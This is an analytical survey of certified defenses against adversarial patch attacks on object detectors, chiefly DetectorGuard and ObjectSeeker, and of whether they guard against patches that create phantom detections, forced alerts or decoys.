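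DetectorGuard's figures for VOC and COCO in the table are higher than those Xiang and Mittal reported with YOLOv4. The later tests used different base detectors, a larger patch and different location classes, and neither paper explains the increase.

The larger patch should have lowered certified recall. A better base detector can't be the whole explanation, since even a hypothetical perfect detector certified only 28.6% of VOC objects against far-patches in the original tests. The other possible explanations are the objectness map and the choice of test images (the original paper used a sample of 500). A more sensitive map would raise both certified recall and false alerts. With YOLOR, both were higher than in the original tests on VOC and COCO and lower on KITTI, which fits a change in the map's sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

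### How much of the object, and with which label

At T = 0, any overlap with the object counts as detection. The bound is above zero whenever more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object, even if the box is tiny. ObjectSeeker could therefore certify 82.3% of KITTI objects against far-patches, even though its detector was set to find 80% of them on clean images, where the test is stricter and requires an IoU above 0.5.

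Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or finding traffic signs, but that a robot steering around large obstacles needs a higher threshold. They also averaged certified recall over all values of T from 0 to 1, using YOLOR on VOC, and got 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches.

Because the bound can't exceed 0.6, the averages could be at most 60% of the figures at T = 0, which is 35.3%, 28.0% and 10.8%. Most objects certified against far-patches and close-patches would therefore keep their certificates at much higher thresholds. Against over-patches, many certificates cover only a small part of the object.

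ObjectSeeker also certifies the label, which DetectorGuard's design can't do. ObjectSeeker treats boxes with different labels as if they didn't overlap, so an attacker can't use a planted "bench" box to delete a "person" box found in a masked image. It guarantees that at least one box with the right label covers part of the object, though the output may also contain other labels. Dropping the label requirement raises certified recall for Swin on VOC from 68.0% to 70.8% against far-patches and from 22.5% to 26.9% against over-patches. It also raises clean AP slightly, because the detector sometimes confuses similar classes, such as cars and buses, when part of the object is blanked out.

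No value of T prevents the box from being too large. Xiang and colleagues therefore designed a variant that certifies IoU, but only against far-patches. It separates masked boxes that are far from the blanked area from those that are near or touching it. The far boxes usually outline a whole object, so the variant can use IoU to recognize duplicates among them. It treats the other boxes as before.

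In this variant, a box can delete a masked box only if their IoU exceeds a threshold τ, now set to 0.8. When several masked boxes overlap this much, the variant keeps the most confident one instead of forming a union. Let B be the area that the masked box shares with the object, A the part of the object that it misses, and C the part of the masked box outside the object. Any box that replaces the masked box then has an IoU with the object of more than

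(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

Suppose the masked box covers 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel object and 500 pixels of background. The bound is (7,200 − 100)/10,500 = 0.68, above the usual threshold of 0.5. If a mask cut the same object in half, a box around the visible half would have an IoU of 0.5 at best, and the bound would be 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the method doesn't extend easily to patches on or near the object.

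With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the variant certified 48.3% of VOC objects against far-patches with YOLOR and 34.9% with Swin. On COCO, the figures were 37.8% and 28.6%. For YOLOR, the stricter standard lowers the certified share by 10.6 percentage points on VOC and 3.7 on COCO.

When Zheng and colleagues attacked both defenses with one patch per image and Faster R-CNN as the base detector, ObjectSeeker's AP was less than one point higher than DetectorGuard's. The choice of measure may also explain why ObjectSeeker's lead was so much smaller in this test. AP counts a box as correct only if it fits the object reasonably well, so a partial or oversized box can satisfy ObjectSeeker's certificate and still count as an error.

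### Alerts and boxes

Xiang and colleagues classify certified defenses by whether a defense may issue an alert in response to an attack and by how closely a box must fit the object.

| | The system may raise an alert | The system must always output boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A box covers part of the object (IoA) | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
| A box fits the object (IoU) | None in their survey | ObjectSeeker's variant, for far-patches |

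Under the IoA standard, a detector can meet an alert-free guarantee without being more useful than one that raises alerts. A system that always outputs a correct box also meets the alert-based standard, but an alert-based system can be converted to meet the alert-free standard too. A designer could take DetectorGuard and replace each alert with boxes that cover the whole image, one for every class. One of these boxes would have the right label and an IoA of 1 with the object, so the system would satisfy an alert-free guarantee, labels included.

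The conversion fails under the IoU standard, where a box around the whole image rarely matches anything. For the IoA guarantees, ObjectSeeker's advantage over an alert-based system is practical, because it still outputs mostly accurate boxes on clean images where DetectorGuard would raise a false alert. However, ObjectSeeker never signals that an attack is under way, so an operator who wants to send someone to look for the patch may prefer an alert.

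Defenses for classifiers differ in the same way. PatchCleanser is designed to recover the right label, while *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies defenses that certify that they will warn of an attack.

### The computing cost

With the default settings, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image, while DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as its base detector. DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the available computing time is less than about 20 times that of the base detector. With more time, ObjectSeeker certifies more, but raising k above 30 increases its certified recall only slightly.

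The masked images are independent, so several graphics processors (GPUs) can share the work. Xiang and colleagues timed this on VOC with k = 10, which requires 41 detector runs per image. At an image size of 1,280 pixels, one NVIDIA RTX A4000 took 771 milliseconds per image and eight took 117. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced the time on eight GPUs to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%.

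These percentages are close to the far-patch result at k = 30, but far-patches are the easiest case for a coarse grid. With ten lines in each direction, the lines are about 9% of the image apart, so one still fits in the gap of more than 10% that defines a far-patch. Closer patches leave less room for a line, and with the wider spacing a mask may have to cover more of the object. The 40-millisecond configuration may therefore lose more protection against close-patches and over-patches than the published figures indicate.

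Eight GPUs are a considerable expense for a single camera. Xiang and colleagues propose running ObjectSeeker on only some frames, or on recorded video, where speed matters less. Newer hardware would also reduce the time per image, but not the number of detector runs.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of patches. To remove two patches, ObjectSeeker must combine two masks, and Xiang and colleagues tried all pairs from a set of 40. For two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches. These figures are estimates rather than certificates, because the tests covered 200 VOC images and only one in 2,500 of the possible location pairs. Zheng and colleagues measured almost no loss of AP when they went from one patch to two, but they reported no result for three and described the growing computation as a major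 barrier to wider use.

### Newer certified defenses

No later defense appears to have surpassed these results. Seven topic searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers since January 2025 and one web search found no newer certified patch defense for object detectors. The searches didn't include news or citation lists, so they could have missed one. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues also supports this, since DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are the only certified defenses among the 11 it covers.

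Most recent work on certifying detectors assumes a different attacker, who can change every pixel but only slightly. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews this work. Its own method trains detectors to be less sensitive to such changes but doesn't certify them. One method it describes, median smoothing, gives guarantees for both boxes and labels but runs the detector 2,000 times per result. Another certifies a runway detector on 128 × 128-pixel image crops. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detectors and datasets.

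An annual competition for verification software included a similarly small test based on the detector YOLOv2 (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The property to prove resembles ObjectSeeker's guarantee, since at least one box must still identify the object after any allowed change. The test, which the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed, uses a much smaller network than the real YOLOv2 and images of 52 × 52 pixels.

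*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers complete YOLO detectors, including the step that removes duplicate boxes. The method estimates the range of a detector's outputs under a distribution of small perturbations, then verifies that the object doesn't disappear within that range. This guarantee is probabilistic, whereas ObjectSeeker's holds for every patch in the threat model. The results aren't comparable with ObjectSeeker's, and a guarantee against small perturbations doesn't carry over to patches.

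Certified patch defenses for classifiers have continued to improve. *CertMask* raises certified accuracy by up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser, and Jacob and colleagues extended certification to classifiers that list all the objects in an image. Neither method produces boxes. DetectorGuard could in principle benefit from a better classifier, but masking defenses run the classifier repeatedly on different copies of the image, so using one would lose much of the speed DetectorGuard gains by computing its features only once.

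## Do these proofs leave phantoms open, or even make them easier?

Neither proof rules out phantoms. DetectorGuard outputs every phantom box that its base detector reports, unless it raises an alert. ObjectSeeker also outputs every phantom box that the detector reports in the original image, and it can add more from the masked copies, so at the same confidence threshold it reports at least as many phantoms as the undefended detector. These conclusions follow from the published algorithms. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a real patch would succeed in creating phantoms.

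### Phantom boxes in DetectorGuard

Suppose a patch on an empty wall makes the base detector report a person. DetectorGuard outputs the box whether the objectness map shows no object there (a benign mismatch) or the patch fools the map too (a match). Xiang and Mittal acknowledge in a footnote that a false-positive attack can also cause a benign mismatch, and they leave such attacks out of the proof. But DetectorGuard never adds boxes of its own, so it doesn't create new phantom boxes.

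A designer could reverse the rule and delete any box without a cluster of lit cells inside it. On clean VOC images, the map has a cluster on fewer than three in ten objects, so this would delete most correct boxes. It also wouldn't guarantee that no phantoms remain. DetectorGuard puts no upper limit on the scores behind the map, so the proof doesn't rule out a patch that creates both a phantom box and the cluster needed to keep it.

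### Forced alerts

An attacker can also try to make DetectorGuard raise an alert, which withholds all the boxes in the image. The detection guarantee provides one way to do this, because DetectorGuard must raise an alert whenever a patch hides a certified object from the base detector. Hiding one dog therefore also removes the correct boxes around every other object in the scene. Xiang and Mittal show three photographs in which a patch made YOLOv4 miss every object, but the objectness map still marked them, which leads to an alert. They count this as a success for the defense, and it is one against a hiding attack, but the alert may also serve an attacker who wants to leave the system without detections for a while.

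A patch might also force an alert where there is no object, by raising scores instead of lowering them. In the published configuration, a patch can change 8 × 8 features, and the windows that contain any of these features together cover 22 × 22 cells, or 21% of the map. If the changed scores were high enough, all 484 cells would be marked as containing an object, and a cluster needs only a few dozen. DetectorGuard would then raise an alert unless the base detector's boxes covered the marked area.

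This is a theoretical worst case. Pixel values are limited, so a real network can't produce infinitely high scores. Xiang and Mittal measured false alerts only on images without a patch. An upper limit on the scores would restrict how much of the map a patch could activate, but a patch could still force some alerts, because the detection guarantee requires an alert whenever a patch hides a certified object from the base detector.

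### More chances for a phantom in ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker outputs the base boxes plus any masked boxes that survive pruning, and pruning doesn't check whether a box contains a real object. A phantom therefore needs to appear in only one of the detector's runs, as long as no base box with the same label already covers most of it.

By default, ObjectSeeker uses 60 lines and makes two masked copies of the image for each. If a patch crosses no line, one copy in each pair blanks it out and the other leaves it fully visible. The detector therefore processes the whole patch 61 times, in 60 masked copies and in the original image.

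Only a very small patch can avoid all the lines. A square patch covering 1% of a square image, as in the earlier example, is about three times as wide as the gap between lines, so it crosses at least three lines in each direction. If it crosses six in total, the mask covers all of it in 54 copies, part of it in 12 and none of it in 54. Counting the original image, at least part of the patch is visible in 67 of the 121 runs.

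The patch looks the same in each of these runs and only the surroundings differ, so the runs aren't independent. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of producing a phantom in any one masked copy. If the 54 copies with an intact patch were independent, the chance of at least one phantom would be 66%. If they always gave the same result, it would stay at 2%. The true figure is probably in between, and nobody appears to have measured it.

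The confidence threshold works against the attacker. ObjectSeeker keeps a masked box only if its confidence exceeds

γₘ = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b)β)

where γ_b is the threshold for base boxes, and α and β are settings between 0 and 1. For YOLOR on VOC, Xiang and colleagues set both to 0.8. If base boxes need a confidence of 0.3, masked boxes then need 0.86. For YOLOR on COCO, α is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so the same base threshold gives only 0.7. The extra runs thus help only a phantom that fails in the original image but reaches a much higher confidence when part of the scene is blank.

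Xiang and colleagues chose the stricter threshold to keep precision high on clean images, where they could measure its effect. On the same images, increasing the number of lines reduced AP by less than half a point, because some of the additional masked boxes survived pruning. These clean-image results don't show how well a threshold of 0.86 resists a patch designed to produce high-confidence detections.

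### False boxes that satisfy the detection guarantee

A false box can also weaken the detection guarantee without breaking it. Suppose a 640 × 480 image shows ten people, ObjectSeeker has certified each of them, and a patch hides them all from the base detector. The masked copies without the patch still yield boxes around the people. If the patch also makes the base detector report one "person" box as large as the image, that box contains every masked "person" box, so ObjectSeeker deletes them all as duplicates and outputs only the large box.

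That box has an IoA of 1 with each of the ten people, so the guarantee holds for all of them at any threshold T below 1. Under ordinary scoring, the same output counts as one false positive and ten missed people, because the box is far too large to match any of them. An operator would learn that the picture contains at least one person.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that boxes covering the entire image satisfy IoA without locating anything. They reply that a defender who always drew huge boxes to exploit this would get poor clean results, which they score by IoU. This is a good answer to the charge that the guarantee is trivial, but it doesn't address an attacker who plants a huge box, because that box wouldn't appear in clean images. The variant of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU does address this attack, but only for far-patches, and its output is still a union that lets phantoms through.

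In DetectorGuard, the planted box doesn't need the right label. One image-sized box labeled "bench" would erase the whole map and prevent an alert, while overlapping every real object enough to satisfy the theorem. Xiang and Mittal suggest making the map more sensitive, so that an attacker has to leave a larger box to avoid an alert. That would help if the larger box fitted the object better, but the proof allows the box to extend far beyond the object.

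A normal-sized "bench" box around a person also satisfies DetectorGuard's guarantee, although ordinary scoring counts it as both a missed person and a false bench. With ObjectSeeker, a "bench" box may appear in the same place as the guaranteed "person" box, and the user must then decide which label to believe.

It is unclear whether a small patch can make a modern detector draw an image-sized box while hiding the real objects. The examples show what the proofs permit, and both proofs assume the attacker can control everything the base detector reports.

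### Any view or every view

ObjectSeeker has to keep a detection that appears in only one masked copy, because that copy may be the only one in which the patch doesn't hide the object. The same rule also lets phantoms through. A simpler system might run a detector on three copies of an image, with the patch blanked out in copy A but visible in copies B and C.

| | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Rule: any copy is enough | Rule: all copies must agree |
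|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car that the patch hides | Found | Missed | Missed | Car reported | Car missed |
| Phantom car that the patch creates | Nothing found | Found | Found | Phantom reported | Phantom rejected |

Accepting a detection from any copy protects against hiding, and requiring all copies to agree protects against phantoms. A two-out-of-three vote would miss the real car and report the phantom here, because the attacker controls two of the votes.

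More generally, suppose a system runs the detector n times, the patch appears in m of those runs, and the system reports an object if at least q runs agree on it. To guarantee that the system reports a real object, at least q of the n − m runs without the patch must find it. To guarantee that it reports no phantom, q must be greater than m, assuming that the runs without the patch produce no false detection at that spot. Both conditions can hold only if

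m < q ≤ n − m

and therefore only if the patch appears in fewer than half of the runs. With three copies and a patch visible in just one, a two-out-of-three vote would satisfy both.

Some certified image classifiers work this way. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) explains that a majority vote with a sufficient margin is provably safe if most of the inputs exclude the patch entirely. ObjectSeeker's masks don't meet this condition, because even the smallest patch appears in 61 of its 121 runs, just over half. No choice of q could therefore provide both guarantees.

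Requiring an object to be detected in every copy made with these masks would reject almost all real objects even without an attack, because the most extreme masks leave visible only a strip about 3% of the image's width or height. A defense based on agreement would need masks that remove the patch but leave most of each object visible. Designing them would probably require knowing the patch's approximate size, which ObjectSeeker doesn't need.

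Certified classifiers that warn of attacks face a milder version of this problem. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* points out that earlier methods can't certify an image if its masked copies receive different labels. Its method, HiCert, can certify some of these images. But a classifier compares only one label per copy, while a detector would also have to decide which boxes in different copies belong to the same object, and an attacker may control some of those boxes.

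The inequality applies to systems that count detections across runs and treat all runs alike. It doesn't rule out a detector with both guarantees, since another design might use one kind of evidence to confirm an object and another to reject a phantom.

### What the experiments measured

The evaluations of both certified detectors report robustness only as certified recall, which phantoms can't change. Similarly, when Jacob and colleagues tested classifiers that list all the objects in an image, attacks that add false labels looked weaker than other attacks, partly because false positives lower precision but not recall.

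Zheng and colleagues tested their appearing attack on nine empirical defenses, but they tested DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker only with hiding patches. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues attacked ObjectSeeker with a pattern covering the whole scene, which is outside the defense's threat model. The result they highlight is also about missed objects. In simulation, recall for people fell by 35 points with ObjectSeeker and by 43 points without it.

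AP provides some indirect evidence, since false boxes with high confidence lower it. In Zheng and colleagues' hiding tests with one patch per image, ObjectSeeker more than doubled YOLOv3's AP, so any false boxes it added didn't outweigh the people it recovered. But under one of Ma and colleagues' attacks, which was outside ObjectSeeker's threat model, AP was much lower with the defense than without it.

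ObjectSeeker never deletes a base box, so if Ma and colleagues ran it as published, with the same base threshold and patches as in the undefended test, the boxes it added must have lowered the AP. Those boxes aren't necessarily phantoms, because a box around half of a real person also counts as an error when the scoring requires a close fit.

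## What protection exists against patches that create false detections?

Stopping phantoms requires an added component that removes boxes with no object behind them. Xiang and Mittal suggest an auxiliary classifier but don't prove that it works. Other teams have built filters that look for the patch itself and have tested them, mostly against hiding attacks. Some certificates limit false detections, but they apply to a different task or a different attacker. None of these methods guarantees that a detector will output no phantom boxes, although some could be adapted to give partial guarantees.

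### A second classifier for every box

Xiang and Mittal crop the image to each box that the base detector reports and pass each crop to the auxiliary classifier. If the classifier returns "background", the system deletes the box. Otherwise it keeps the box and uses the classifier's label. The ObjectSeeker paper suggests the same step.

How well this works depends on how much of the box the patch fills. If a 32 × 32 pixel patch makes the detector report a car on a 200 × 200 pixel stretch of empty road, the patch fills only 2.6% of the crop. The rest is road, so the classifier will probably return "background", but this isn't guaranteed. DetectorGuard's certified classifier would be a poor choice because it puts no upper limit on scores, so a few corrupted features could outweigh all the road.

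If the phantom box is only 36 × 36 pixels, the patch fills 79% of the crop, and an attacker who can fool the detector may also be able to fool the classifier. Xiang and Mittal accept this outcome, arguing that the system has located the patch correctly and that the wrong label is acceptable "because the class label for patches is undefined".

This argument has some merit, since a guard who goes to the place marked by the box will find the patch. But by the DetectorGuard paper's definition, a "person" box around a poster is a false positive. What a system does next also depends on the label it receives, and a car may brake for a "pedestrian" on a billboard whatever the correct label for the patch is. The auxiliary classifier is therefore weakest against the most direct form of the attack, in which the patch is the whole phantom object. This case is not rare. The phantom stop sign that Zhao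 and colleagues filmed from a moving car was a printed poster.

The published version of this add-on can also break DetectorGuard's detection guarantee, because the auxiliary classifier deletes boxes only after DetectorGuard has compared the base detector's boxes with the objectness map. Suppose a patch on a dog leaves the base detector's box intact but makes the auxiliary classifier return "background". The box matches the dog's cluster on the map, so DetectorGuard raises no alert. The classifier then deletes the box, and the dog goes undetected.

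Running the auxiliary classifier before the comparison solves this problem. If it deletes the dog's box, the dog's cluster has no matching box, and DetectorGuard raises an alert. The original proof still applies because it assumes nothing about the base detector, so the detector and filter together can count as the base detector. ObjectSeeker has no alert mechanism, so if a filter deletes the box that ObjectSeeker's proof guarantees, the object goes undetected.

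### Using a certified classifier as the filter

A certified classifier could provide a proof for boxes that are much larger than the patch. One candidate is HiCert, from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. It classifies the full image and a set of copies, each with one area masked. Together, the masks cover every possible position of a patch of a given size. HiCert raises a warning if any copy gets a different label from the full image, or gets the same label with confidence below a threshold τ.

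Suppose a system deletes every box whose crop triggers a warning. Suppose also that, without a patch, the classifier labels each masked copy of a crop of empty road either as background or as an object with confidence below τ. If a patch makes the classifier label the full crop "car", one of the masks still covers the patch, so that masked copy is the same as it would be without the attack. The classifier therefore labels that copy either as something other than "car" or as "car" with confidence below τ, and HiCert raises a warning in both cases. The system then deletes the box, so no patch of the given size can create a phantom there.

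On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, HiCert's certified accuracy is 0.1 percentage points below its accuracy on clean images, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for the previous best method. But part of this gain comes from images that trigger a warning even without a patch. If the classifier labels the full image correctly but a masked copy incorrectly, the mismatch is enough to trigger a warning.

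In a phantom filter, such a warning deletes a correct box when it occurs on a real object, but does no harm on empty road, where there is no correct box to delete. A designer would therefore need to know what share of background crops HiCert certifies and what share of real objects it deletes. ImageNet results can't provide either figure for a detector, because ImageNet has no background class and its photographs are not crops from a detector's boxes.

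HiCert certifies only clean images with known labels, whereas *MRCert* can also certify images encountered in deployment. If an image shows no sign of an attack, its label must stay the same under every combination of three masks. If it does, MRCert looks for a first mask that, once applied, leaves the label unchanged under every combination of three more. The first mask is meant to remove the actual patch, and the other three account for a possible second patch.

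When this test succeeds, no change within a single patch-sized region can alter the label that MRCert returns. Replacing the patch with the wall behind it is such a change, so MRCert would return the same label for the clean crop. A system could use this guarantee to filter detections, discarding any box unless MRCert certifies an object label for its crop. A patch could then create a phantom only where the classifier would have mistaken the background for an object anyway.

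That exception could matter, because the attacker can try to steer the detector toward a crop that the classifier gets wrong. A 224 × 224 pixel box has 37,249 possible positions in a 416 × 416 pixel image. If the classifier misclassified one empty crop in a thousand as an object, about 37 of those positions would be open to attack.

The rule would also delete many real objects. On clean ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 57.8% of images against patches 16 pixels wide, and for 39.5% against patches 32 pixels wide. On ImageNette, a ten-category subset, the figures were 95.7% and 89.6%. A camera system that detects only a few kinds of object might come closer to the ImageNette results, but its crops would often be smaller and less clear than these photographs. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card,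 or about 2.4 seconds per image, and a detector would have to repeat the check for every box.

The size of the box limits both methods. In the harder of the MRCert tests, the patch is one-seventh as wide as the crop. A box would have to be 224 pixels wide for a 32-pixel patch to meet that ratio, which is more than half the width of the images on which Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard. At the scale of those images, over a third of the objects in VOC and two-thirds of those in COCO are smaller than 64 × 64 pixels, so the same patch would fill at least a quarter of the box's area.

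A certified filter would thus leave the attacker mainly with small phantoms close to the patch. The filter would still be useful, since a patch in one corner could no longer produce a truck on the other side of the image. A system could also remove the small phantoms by deleting every box below a minimum size, but it would then miss every small real object.

### Filters that look for the patch

Many empirical defenses search the image for a patch and remove or smooth the suspicious area before the detector runs. In principle, this works against both attacks. Phantoms should be easier to stop because removing the patch leaves nothing to detect, whereas a hidden object must still be recognizable with part of it blanked out. Blanking out too much also does no harm when the patch is on an empty background, such as a bare wall.

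The filters differ in how they recognize a patch. Zheng and colleagues describe LGS, which smooths areas where pixel values vary unusually strongly, and NAPGuard, which uses a detector trained to find patches. NutNet belongs to a group of defenses based on generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like. These defenses treat content that doesn't fit the model as suspect, even if it resembles no known patch.

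Averaged over the benchmark's 11 detectors, NutNet raised AP for people under hiding attacks from 30.7 to 76.5, just ahead of PAD (76.1) and NAPGuard (75.9). Its advantage was larger in the worst combination of attack and detector, where AP was 55.8 with NutNet, 46.9 with NAPGuard and 41.0 with PAD. However, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's AP from 65.1 to 63.7. It takes about 71 milliseconds per image.

NutNet achieved this even though it was only average at outlining the patches. NAPGuard outlined them best but let more attacks succeed. A filter probably doesn't have to remove a whole patch to disrupt it, so a high score for finding patches is weak evidence of protection against hiding or phantom-object attacks.

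There is much less evidence on phantoms than on hiding. On some detectors, the benchmark's only patch designed to create a phantom had little effect even without a defense, so a filter could do little to improve the result. The tests with printed patches covered 540 frames at different distances, angles and light levels, but they also concern hiding, because they measured whether the detector still found the attacked person.

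Phantom patches may also be harder for these filters to recognize. Zheng and colleagues describe appearing attacks as using patches disguised to resemble the target object. They find that natural-looking patches are difficult to defend against because they are statistically close to ordinary images. A patch that resembles a person could therefore look normal to a generative model for the same reason it fools the detector.

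An attacker who knows the defense can deliberately aim for this. Adaptive hiding attacks weakened many of the defenses in the benchmark, although defenses that use random models or rely on properties common to all patches were more robust. Retraining on the benchmark's images improved existing defenses by an average of 15 AP points, but this retraining doesn't help much against phantoms if nearly all the training patches are designed to hide people.

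### Certified precision under small changes

The first certified defense for object detectors, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), limits false detections, but its threat model doesn't include patches. It assumes an attacker who may change every pixel as long as the total change is small. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each color value, and it must stay below a limit ε, which is 0.36 in the main experiments.

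Their method, median smoothing, adds random noise to the image 2,000 times and runs the detector on each noisy version. For each coordinate of a box, it outputs the median of the 2,000 results. A small change to the image can shift the distribution of these results only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the median under attack must lie between two percentiles of the results for the clean image:

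Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 90% of the noisy runs put the left edge of a box between pixels 100 and 104, with the rest split evenly on either side, the attacker can't move the reported edge out of that range by more than the next few results. Because the method estimates the percentiles from samples, each bound holds with 99.999% confidence instead of certainty.

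The same approach can limit the number of boxes. The method gives each possible detection a slot in a list of fixed length and fills the empty slots with a special value. It sorts the boxes by position and class, so that the same object usually ends up in the same slot. The bounds then show which slots might hold a box under some allowed change, and the number of these slots is an upper limit on the number of boxes. This makes it possible to compute two certified measures:

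certified recall = boxes proved correct / real objects

certified precision = boxes proved correct / largest possible number of boxes

The table shows how both measures change as the attacker becomes stronger. The tests used 500 COCO images and a high confidence threshold. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| Limit ε | Precision | Recall | Largest number of boxes per 100 real objects |
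|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (measured) | 89.3% | 16.1% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 43 |

At ε = 0.36, the detector may output up to 32 boxes per 100 real objects, of which the method proves nine correct. The other 23 may be phantoms or correct boxes for which the proof failed. Certified precision falls faster than certified recall because a stronger attacker can both spoil correct boxes and make the detector output more boxes.

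These bounds are probably loose. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%, although a stronger attack might have lowered it further. Smoothing also reduced YOLOv3's AP on clean images from 48.7 to about 32, and the certified AP was only about 4.

The threat model does not cover even the smallest visible patch. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, almost five times the limit. Chiang and colleagues suggest extending the method to patches by borrowing from a patch defense for classifiers. This could mean running the detector on n partial views of the image, chosen so that a patch appears in at most k of them. The attacker could then move the median by at most k places in the sorted list of results. If a slot was empty in more than n/2 + k views, no patch could put a phantom there. But a real object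 would have to be found in a similar majority of views, which is difficult if each view shows only a small part of the scene.

### Certified labels for single pixels

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a label, such as road, person or sky, without drawing boxes. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), by Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, presents certificates for this task. According to *MRCert*, it adapts derandomized smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers.

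Derandomized smoothing classifies many views of an image, each showing only a small part of it, and takes a vote. If each view is a vertical strip 20 pixels wide, with one view for each of the image's 224 columns, a patch 32 pixels wide can overlap at most 51 strips. An attacker who switches 51 votes from one label to another can close a gap of 102 votes, so any label with a larger lead is certain to win. For segmentation, the certificate has to hold for each pixel's label separately.

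This kind of certificate can apply to the label "road" as well as to "person", so it could help against phantoms. A system could delete every "person" box in which fewer than half of the pixels have the label "person". If a patch can't change the labels of most of the road pixels in a box, the system would delete a phantom person there.

To turn this into a guarantee for a detector, a designer would need to know where the uncertified pixels are, not just what fraction of all pixels is certified. If a method certified 95% of the pixels in a 416 × 416 image, the remaining 5% could form a 93 × 93 square, large enough for a phantom. Pixel labels also don't separate one object from the next. In a crowd, most pixels already have the label "person", so the rule would accept additional boxes drawn across several real people. Jacob and colleagues note that robustness is harder to define for segmentation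 and object detection than for classification.

### Proving that a class is absent

PatchDEMUX, a defense by Jacob and colleagues for classifiers that list the objects in an image, limits false detections under patch attacks. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a dog?", and protects each answer with PatchCleanser.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier report a dog in an image that doesn't contain one. PatchCleanser classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. At least one mask covers the patch, and for that copy the classifier returns "no dog". Since this answer differs from the majority, PatchCleanser adds each of the 36 masks in turn to that copy. If the answer is always "no dog", PatchCleanser accepts it. A copy in which the patch is still visible can't have its answer accepted by this test, because one of the added masks covers the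 patch and changes the answer.

The proof requires the classifier to give the right answer on the clean image under every pair of masks. It works the same way whether that answer is "dog" or "no dog", so the same procedure protects against both hiding a class and adding one. The limit on vote counting from the previous section doesn't apply here, because the prediction on a single masked copy can override the predictions on all the others.

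PatchDEMUX counts every class that is present and certified as a guaranteed true positive, and every class that is absent but not certified as a possible false positive. Certified precision is then

guaranteed true positives / (guaranteed true positives + possible false positives)

This count is too pessimistic if the attacker has only one patch. A false "dog" may require a patch in the lower left corner and a false "bus" may require one at the top, but a single patch can't be in both places. Jacob and colleagues therefore also compute the largest number of errors that a patch at any one location could cause. The table gives their corrected results for COCO, which has 80 classes, with a patch covering about 2% of the image. The last column is calculated from the certified precision.

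| Certified recall | Certified precision | Possible false labels per 100 guaranteed correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.7% | 5 |
| 50% | 56.0% | 78 |
| 75% | 26.4% | 279 |

These figures combine the worst location for adding false labels with the worst location for hiding real ones, although a single patch may not be able to do both. Against an attacker who only wants to add false labels, certified precision at 50% recall rises to 62.1%. On clean images, the defense lowers AP from 91.1 to 85.3. The certificates become much weaker for patches of 8% of the image or more, and almost none remain at 32%.

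A certified absence applies to the whole image, so a designer could use it to filter an ordinary detector's output. The system would run the detector and PatchDEMUX on the same image and delete every box whose class PatchDEMUX marks as absent. If the absence of people is certified for an image, no allowed patch could add a "person" box anywhere in it. This guarantee against phantom boxes would cover only that class, and only images that contain no member of it. In a scene with one real person, "person" is a correct label, so the filter would leave any number of phantom "person" boxes in place.

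The veto would also work when the patch fills the phantom's box, where a classifier that sees only the crop fails. PatchDEMUX examines the whole image, so a patch that covers 2% of the image covers 2% of what PatchDEMUX sees, however small the phantom is. A system could also combine the veto with ObjectSeeker. If ObjectSeeker certifies a person and PatchDEMUX certifies that the image contains people, the guaranteed "person" box can't be vetoed. The system could then guarantee, in the same image, that it detects this person and that no patch adds a car. Both proofs would have to cover the patch, and the combination would be slow. PatchDEMUX takes a median of 5.7 seconds per image with 36 masks, compared with 31 milliseconds for the undefended classifier.

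The more serious drawback is that the veto can delete correct boxes around small objects. The masks must be able to cover a patch of the assumed size at any position, so they can also cover any real object that fits inside such a patch. Suppose the only person in a clean image is far enough away to fit. When a mask covers the person, the classifier returns "no person", and adding more masks doesn't change the answer unless the classifier mistakes something else for a person. PatchDEMUX then returns "no person" for the image, and the veto deletes the correct box.

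## Does either guarantee cover a decoy built to look like a real target?

Neither guarantee covers a decoy, a physical object built to pass for a real target. The detection guarantee applies only to real objects, so it places no limit on boxes around fake ones. A no-phantom guarantee would have to exclude those boxes, but a detector that works from images alone can't reject a good enough copy without also missing real objects.

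Suppose an inflatable tank stands alone in a field and ObjectSeeker reports a tank. Any output would satisfy the detection guarantee here, because the image contains no real tank to miss.

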